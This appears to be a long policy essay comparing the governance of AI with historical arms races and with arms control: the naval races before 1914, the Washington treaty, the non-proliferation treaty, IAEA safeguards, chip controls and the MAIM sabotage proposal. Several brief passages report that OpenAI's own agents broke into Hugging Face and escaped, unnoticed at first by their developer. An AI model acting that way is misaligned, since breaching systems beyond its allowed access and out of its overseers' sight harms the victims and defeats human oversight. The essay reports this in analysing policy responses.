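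The American AI Security Act would require government reviewers to examine powerful models before release. Its sponsors had already announced a bill on security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. These mandatory reviews would go beyond a presidential order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary system, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They could still come too late to stop a breach like the one in July, because the model involved was still being tested.

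A policy window can also lead to a law that weakens existing rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, now wants it to override only state laws that are less strict than it is. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

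Binding rules on advanced chips came much faster that autumn. On 29 October The New York Times reported suspected Chinese espionage involving the chipmaker Nvidia and one of its customers. By 23 November the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips and put the customer on its trade blacklist. The department may already have been preparing some of these measures, but it also had the legal power to act without a new law, whereas no federal agency had clear authority to stop OpenAI from running a dangerous test.

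### How far were the conditions met?

The incidents met Kingdon's first condition. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which may slow the building of AI infrastructure but do not make the models safer.

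Solutions were available too, but their supporters had not agreed on one. Members of Congress were considering shutdown powers, reviews before release, audits and liability, and most of these proposals predated July. The incidents were also not the only source of pressure. Senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about AI, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

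Politics was the main obstacle. The White House opposed new regulation, and the Democrats who won both houses of Congress do not take control until January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Early Republican support has been modest. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

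Several of Balleisen's conditions were missing as well. The breaches at Hugging Face had a clear culprit and were soon followed by similar cases, but the victims were companies and the damage, unlike that of an oil spill, was mostly invisible. Later disruptions were harder to attribute. When a series of computer failures halted American air travel and interrupted some banking services in November, the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing systems rather than cyberattacks.

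The conditions for a treaty were even weaker. No AI body combines technical staff, legal experience and members from rival powers as the IAEA does, and the summer's breaches did little obvious harm across borders. But the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

It is too early to say that the 2026 incidents failed to bring new rules. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and 17 months after the Hugging Face breach is December 2027. If Congress passes an AI law by then, it will be hard to tell how much the breach contributed, because the election changed who controls Congress and at least one of the main bills was under discussion before the agents escaped.

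## What do the two world wars show about arms races and arms limits?

After the First World War caused nearly 40 million casualties, governments founded the League of Nations to settle disputes, limited their battleships and banned the use of poison gas. Most of the limits on weapons had failed by 1937, and a deadlier war began in Europe two years later. Comparing the rivalry between the United States and China over AI with Europe before 1914 means citing a failure to prevent catastrophe, and the lesson depends on what went wrong.

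### How a murder became a world war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia a month later, and Russia mobilised its army to help the Serbs. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

One explanation for arms races is the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too and everyone is less safe. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose, 2014) reports that Germany raised its army spending by half in 1913. Russia, still rebuilding after Japan defeated it in 1905, approved a programme in June 1914 to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent by 1917.

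German generals concluded that they would lose a later war. "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us," said Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, a few weeks before the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Even a government that dislikes war can reason this way. Suppose it values peace at 0, victory at −10 because of the deaths and damage, and defeat at −100. It thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning now but only 30 per cent in three years. A war now is then worth −46 on average, and a war later −73. If the government thinks a later war is more than 63 per cent likely, it does better to attack at once. A treaty that kept the government's chance of winning at 60 per cent would remove this reason to attack, because a later war would be no worse than an immediate one.

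Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) puts much of the blame for the First World War on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders. To a government that believes attacking first wins wars, a few days' delay looks fatal. His later article, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues more generally that war is more likely when conquest is easy. The political scientist Keir Lieber objected in 2007 that German planners had expected a long and difficult war. If so, they attacked for some reason other than overconfidence.

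Mobilisation plans also left diplomats little time. Germany intended to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready, and to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. Russia could have mobilised and then waited, but Germany could not, because its plan left no time. On 1 August a mistaken report suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

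### The naval race

From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he hoped would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. In 1906 Britain launched the Dreadnought, a faster battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It made older battleships obsolete, and because Britain had far more of these than Germany, Britain lost part of its lead.

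Germans then feared a surprise attack by Britain, and in 1909 the British feared that Germany was building ships faster than it admitted. Britain raised taxes and built more ships. Brose counts 37 modern British battleships and battle cruisers, finished or planned, against Germany's 26. 1914-1918-Online's *The Making of a Naval Race* counts 45 for Britain, but both sources show that Germany had lost the race.

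Britain and Germany tried to negotiate a limit on warship building between 1909 and 1912. Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused, because its neutrality might have let Germany defeat France and Russia. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on these talks, tests the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's claim that disarmament can't succeed until the parties settle their political quarrel. The talks fit his claim, since the two sides disagreed more about France than about ships.

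Historians dispute whether the naval race helped cause the war. According to 1914-1918-Online, it badly damaged relations but did not cause the decision to fight, because politicians had learned to set it aside. Brose thinks it brought Britain into the war, since British leaders feared what Germany could do at sea once it had destroyed the French fleet. But his best evidence about Germany's own decision concerns the Russian army rather than the naval race.

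### Did Germany want the war?

In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued from government files that Germany had sought to dominate Europe and had knowingly risked a general war to do it. His evidence included a list of war aims from September 1914, but critics replied that a list from after the war began can't prove what anyone wanted before it. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among leaders in several capitals who took risks without seeing where they would lead. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus in this debate as "fragile and short-lived".

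The two accounts imply different policies. If Clark is right, better information and a few more weeks of talks might have prevented the war. If Fischer is right, reassuring Germany would have been useless, and an early British threat to fight might have worked better. Moltke's remarks suggest a third possibility, that German leaders chose war deliberately but partly out of fear. In that case, preventing the war would have meant convincing them that they could live safely beside a stronger Russia.

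### Do arms races usually end in war?

A single war can't show how dangerous arms races are in general. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each pair of states, Wallace multiplied the growth rates of their military spending and treated a high result as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71.

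Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result. Wallace had divided the world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries, so one catastrophe counted several times in favour of his theory. His index multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so it could also score a one-sided build-up as a race. Rates of 20 per cent and 5 per cent give 100, the same as two rates of 10 per cent. After correcting these problems, Diehl found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most wars began without such a build-up.

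Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a link between arms races and war in every combination, even after removing the contested pairs from the world wars. The table gives one count from each study.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
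|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most convincing because they don't depend on one disputed measure. In her count, a dispute was about three times as likely to end in war if it followed an arms race, though nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races still ended without war. States that expect to fight also have more reason to arm, so the figures do not show that the weapons caused the wars.

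In a 1958 essay, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races to build more weapons are more dangerous than races to build better ones. A new technology can let the weaker side catch up, as the Dreadnought did, whereas a race in numbers costs more every year until one side falls clearly behind. AI competition is both kinds of race, because developers compete to invent better methods and to collect more chips.

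### The limits on battleships

After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan began another naval race that none of them could easily afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three scrap 66 large warships, including many still under construction. The treaty they signed in February 1922 with France and Italy set a limit on each country's total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers:

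| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years and capped new battleships at 35,000 tons each. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases on most of their western Pacific islands. The three powers and France signed a separate agreement to respect each other's Pacific possessions. These agreements fit Morgenthau's claim about political settlements better than the idea that arms control can work alone. American codebreakers also helped by reading telegrams that showed how low a ratio Japan would accept.

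The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were easy to count without them because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. A ship's weight was harder to check. In 1936 an Italian cruiser stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found it was well over the legal weight limit. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed in those instead until a second treaty, in 1930, set limits for the three largest fleets.

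Many Japanese officers resented their lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaties had stopped a battleship race for more than a decade and saved their members a lot of money, which is more than the talks before 1914 achieved. They did not settle the quarrel over China and the Pacific that later led to war.

### Disarmed Germany, poison gas and the League

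The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Allied inspectors destroyed huge quantities of weapons, but the German army moved some forbidden work abroad. It trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and a German-backed firm designed submarines in the Netherlands. The Manchester Guardian reported on the cooperation with the Soviets in December 1926, but the inspectors still left the next month. In 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription, and Britain soon agreed to let him build a fleet 35 per cent as large as its own. Inspectors had missed some violations, but by 1935 Germany was breaking the treaty openly and other governments were unwilling to use force to stop it.

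The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, though countries could still make and store it. Italy ratified the protocol and then gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. In Europe, the armies of the Second World War had large stocks of gas but hardly used it on the battlefield, although the Nazis murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps.

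Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, since the countries attacked with gas, Ethiopia and China, could not reply in kind. Germany had nerve gases that the Allies lacked, but its experts believed that the Allies had them too. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro also found that armies disliked gas because it didn't suit their plans, and had prepared poorly to use it. A similar ban on AI weapons would have neither of these supports if victims could not tell who had attacked them and armies valued the weapons highly.

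The League of Nations was supposed to give these agreements some force. It stopped a border war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925, when the great powers agreed on what to do. But major decisions needed unanimity, and the United States never joined. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League took more than a year to condemn the invasion, and Japan then left the League. The League's sanctions against Italy for invading Ethiopia omitted oil, which Italy's army needed most. A conference on general disarmament opened in 1932, but Germany walked out the following year.

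### Is the competition over AI an arms race?

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, told The Economist in 2023 that the United States and China were in a situation like the one before the First World War. He said neither had much room for concessions and any disturbance could lead to catastrophe. He thought the rapid progress of AI left them five to ten years to find a way to get along.

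According to Hatz, most scholars who study the question would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race. AI, unlike a battleship, is a general-purpose technology. If China develops a better system for designing medicines, Americans may benefit from them. States can still race to build AI weapons, but anyone who sees every new model as a weapon may provoke the hostility they fear. Some scholars prefer the term "technology race". One model of such a race, cited by Hatz, suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that safety research can backfire by encouraging them to deploy immature systems sooner. Another study she reviews uses the space race to show how much countries will compete for prestige. Prestige also mattered in the naval race, where German naval leaders struggled to admit they had lost.

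The comparison with 1914 can still hold even though AI isn't a weapon. Railways were also a general-purpose technology. They carried grain and passengers, but they also determined how fast an army could reach the border. French loans for Russian railways worried German planners because better lines would let Russia attack sooner. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one side produce weapons or break into networks much faster than the other.

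*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger in five essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. One contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI projects because it believes the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if that belief is wrong. The German generals reasoned the same way. Mueller suggests making data centres harder to destroy, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals access to some of the technology. Retaliation would be the hardest to rely on, because the victim of sabotage or a cyberattack may not know who did it. James Fearon thinks even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, such an attack would rest on a mistaken belief, whereas the German generals were right that Russia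 was getting stronger in 1914.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states don't know how close their rivals are. She thinks shortening this period could make war less likely. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an opponent might read a blockade or a threat. Her argument depends on states being able to see roughly what their rivals are doing, for example from published tests, computing power and electricity use. She acknowledges that a country could lose out by disclosing more than its rivals.

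Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger. Some companies once held a model back for months, but companies now give outside testers only days or weeks with some new models. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if competitors do. In Tan's model of two rivals, the fear of coming second makes both deploy too early, which supports Brundage's view.

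The events before 1914 support only part of Kreps's case. More openness about shipbuilding might have calmed the British in 1909. But Moltke wanted war sooner because he knew fairly clearly what the Russian army would look like by 1917, so clear information about a rival's progress reassures only when that progress is tolerable. In Kreps's argument, most of the calming effect also comes from transparency, which governments could pursue without speeding up AI development. They would still face a problem the admirals didn't have, because AI developers may not know what their own systems have done. OpenAI, for example, did not at first know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

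Arms limits would be harder to design for AI than for battleships. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors who checked one would also see a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military systems recognisable, perhaps by using separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might cooperate to keep access to valuable government contracts. The Washington treaty suggests that rivals can accept such rules when the rules save money, though countries could remove a watermark far more easily than they could hide a battleship.

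An agreement on AI might also collapse faster than the naval treaties did. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving those treaties, and its next battleship, the Yamato, took four years to build. A developer that had paused a training run but kept its chips, data and staff could resume within days. Tan expects verification to slow a race in its early stages but to leave it unstable near the end, when either side could abandon the limits and finish first, though an agreement to share the prize would reduce the temptation.

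## Can the controls on nuclear weapons be copied for AI?

After 1945 governments tried to prevent a third world war without settling the quarrels that might have caused one. They failed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they limited which countries had them, sent inspectors to count uranium and plutonium, capped the largest arsenals and set up lines of communication for a crisis. Writers on AI have proposed AI counterparts to almost all of these measures.

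### How deterrence works

The victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations and gave five countries a veto in its Security Council. The veto encouraged the great powers to stay, which they had not done in the League of Nations, but it also stopped the council from acting against any of them. Many scholars credit the peace among those powers mainly to nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making sure the attacker would lose more than it could gain.

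A country with 1,000 nuclear warheads that loses 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack can still destroy 50 cities with the rest, so even a nearly perfect attack would ruin the attacker. By the late 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union could retaliate like this, partly because they had missiles on submarines that the other side could not find. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction. Because a nuclear war is ruinous whenever it starts, there is less reason to hurry than there was for the German generals of 1914, who preferred a war at once to a worse war later.

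Deterrence doesn't protect anyone against a false alarm, though, and it gives other countries a reason to want bombs of their own.

### Why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make uranium for weapons, so inspectors of national plants would have had to guess what the owners intended. Under the proposal, anyone other than the authority who built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

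Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the UN that June. He added a rule that no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

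Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on a bomb and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make them. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Other scholars in the review also blame American secrecy and domestic politics for the plan's failure. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

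AI diplomacy has met similar suspicion. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China naturally regards any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

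### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. To prevent this, governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

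Nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. It is hard to say how much the treaty did to keep the number this low. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building bombs in the 1970s. But the treaty let a country give up the option of building a bomb with some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same.

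Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share a view of what a stable balance would be.

### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

The inspectors come from the IAEA, founded in 1957. They concentrate on uranium and plutonium because these are the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, so getting 25 kilograms of it takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. Separating it requires specialised machinery, usually thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a country needs another plant to extract it from the used fuel.

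For each material, the agency has defined the amount that might be enough for a country to make one bomb, and set a target for how quickly inspectors should notice if that much goes missing.

| Material | Amount | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, already separated | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | One month |
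| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | One year |

The method works like stocktaking in a shop. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. It should have 220 kg left. If inspectors find only 211 kg, then 9 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than enough for a bomb. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

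Measurement errors become serious at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and seals, so that nobody can move material without leaving evidence.

### What Iraq and North Korea revealed

This accounting covered only the material a country declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at a complex that earlier inspectors had visited regularly.

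In response, the agency's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, and must admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can find traces of enriched uranium on it long after the material is gone. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 countries have brought it into force.

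North Korea built nuclear bombs even though inspectors did their job. It admitted them in 1992 and said it had separated plutonium only once, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew what was happening, as they had when Hitler rearmed, and again would not go to war to stop it.

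### Hotlines and limits on the largest arsenals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a hotline. In 1987 they agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where officials exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often suggest these centers, which still operate around the clock, as a model for AI.

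From 1972 the two countries also limited their long-range weapons by treaty. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Each side could check the other's compliance through satellites, data exchanges and inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

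President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year. The American case against an extension was that the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, while experts expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030, so China has little reason to accept limits now. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

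On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Copying the nuclear system for AI would mean copying one whose most ambitious limits have lapsed.

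### A ban without inspectors

Governments went further with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids every member to develop or stockpile them, but it provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system,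 arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, because such weapons are much harder to inspect for than nuclear ones. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and a stolen vial of microbes can be grown into any quantity. AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones in both respects. Defenders and attackers can use the same model to find software flaws, and a thief with one copy can make as many more as he likes.

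### Would an atomic agency work for AI?

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. A similar agency could set safety standards, inspect data centres and check developers' claims about their models.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against expecting too much. She points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency. They gave it the powers they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

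A common objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear crises have been disputes about where that line lies, and that negotiators had to draw it. This is fair, but inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, which suits a power station, or 90 per cent, which suits a bomb. No comparable measurement shows what someone will do with a general-purpose AI model.

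Another difficulty is that private companies develop most frontier AI and guard their methods. A *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy adds that officials can track nuclear material much better than the components of AI, and that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Röhrlich doubts that Hiroshima's effect was that simple, since several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

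Rivals might start by exchanging safety techniques, as the United States did with the Soviet Union and China over nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's study of those exchanges, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing more complex techniques required more trust, because explaining them risked revealing secrets about the weapons. Methods for controlling a frontier model are likely to be complex too, so sharing them would probably require a lot of trust.

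### Are AI chips like uranium?

Nobody can count dangerous models the way inspectors count plutonium, so several proposals would control the chips needed to train them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also in Hatz's review, is named after President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under this proposal, member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that don't join.

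| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few countries, in specialised plants | Very few companies | Anyone with enough chips, data and skill |
| Ordinary uses | Few | Many | Many |
| How an outsider could find it | Radiation and chemical traces | Sales records, and the power that large data centres use | Hardly at all |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve | One copy |
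| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in manufacturing. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Developers also need many chips. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2024, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training a frontier model in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips, which are hard to hide.

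That number shrinks as methods improve. If each year's improvements cut the calculations required to a third, the same training run would take about 3,200 chips after two years and 1,100 after three. To keep catching it, an agency would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, which the IAEA has never had to do for plutonium, and would eventually be inspecting ordinary businesses.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the most capable models at any time will still need the most chips. Controls would then delay the spread of new abilities, even if they could not stop it for good, and give defenders time to prepare.

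The biggest difference is that a trained model can be copied. Weights that fill two terabytes fit in the memory of fewer than 30 H100s, so a thief needs about a thousandth as many chips to run one copy as the developer needed to train the model. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium yields about one bomb and the owner can tell that it is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Chip controls can limit who trains frontier models and how many copies run at once, but they can't recover a model that has leaked.

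A country can also rent chips abroad. Chinese developers have done this through foreign data centres, which the American restrictions of 16 November 2026 were meant to prevent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government is also investigating possible chip smuggling. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the United States will no longer be able to deny it advanced chips.

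The two controls also differ politically. The Soviet Union helped found the group of countries that agreed in the 1970s to restrict nuclear exports, because it too wanted fewer nuclear powers. The United States restricts chip exports to keep its main rival behind, so it can't expect that rival to help enforce the rules.

### Non-proliferation with rules of use

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager proposed a broader arrangement called NPT+ in 2024. Countries with the most powerful AI would stop it from spreading, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons, and would accept norms on their own use of it. They chose this model because it has the strongest historical precedent of any international arrangement for powerful military technologies. They think AI may eventually need international control closer to what the American committee proposed in 1946.

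Like the NPT, this would divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it. The leaders could still race each other or lose control of a system in their own laboratories. The argument for accepting these flaws is that a small group with a common interest can reach agreement sooner than the whole world can, and that having fewer developers leaves fewer places where an accident could start. Countries outside the group would want a share of the benefits in return, and civilian AI is worth much more to them than civilian nuclear technology was.

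### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that deterrence could restrain AI development even without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try to build such a system.

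Mutual destruction is a threat to punish an attack after it happens, and a nuclear attack would be obvious. Under MAIM, a rival has to discover a project and wreck it before it succeeds. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 20. If rivals have an even chance of stopping it in time, the state can expect to gain 30 (50 minus 20), so it goes ahead. Rivals can deter it only if their chance of stopping it is above 80 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that each side must be able to see the other's projects and sabotage them.

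These conditions might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states could make their AI projects very resistant to spies and hackers. The only threat left would then be a missile strike, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist anyway, not calling for attacks. They suggest ways to make that situation more stable, such as agreeing on which responses are proportionate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. Inspections would help, but rivals who trusted each other enough to allow them could probably agree on limits too.

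Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack had led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. In both cases, the sabotage at most delayed the programme.

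### The American-Chinese channel

The agreements between the United States and China most resemble the hotline. After the failed talks in Switzerland, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration showed little interest in going further until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

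In September, China and the US held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced further talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports, while Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the term "artificial intelligence".

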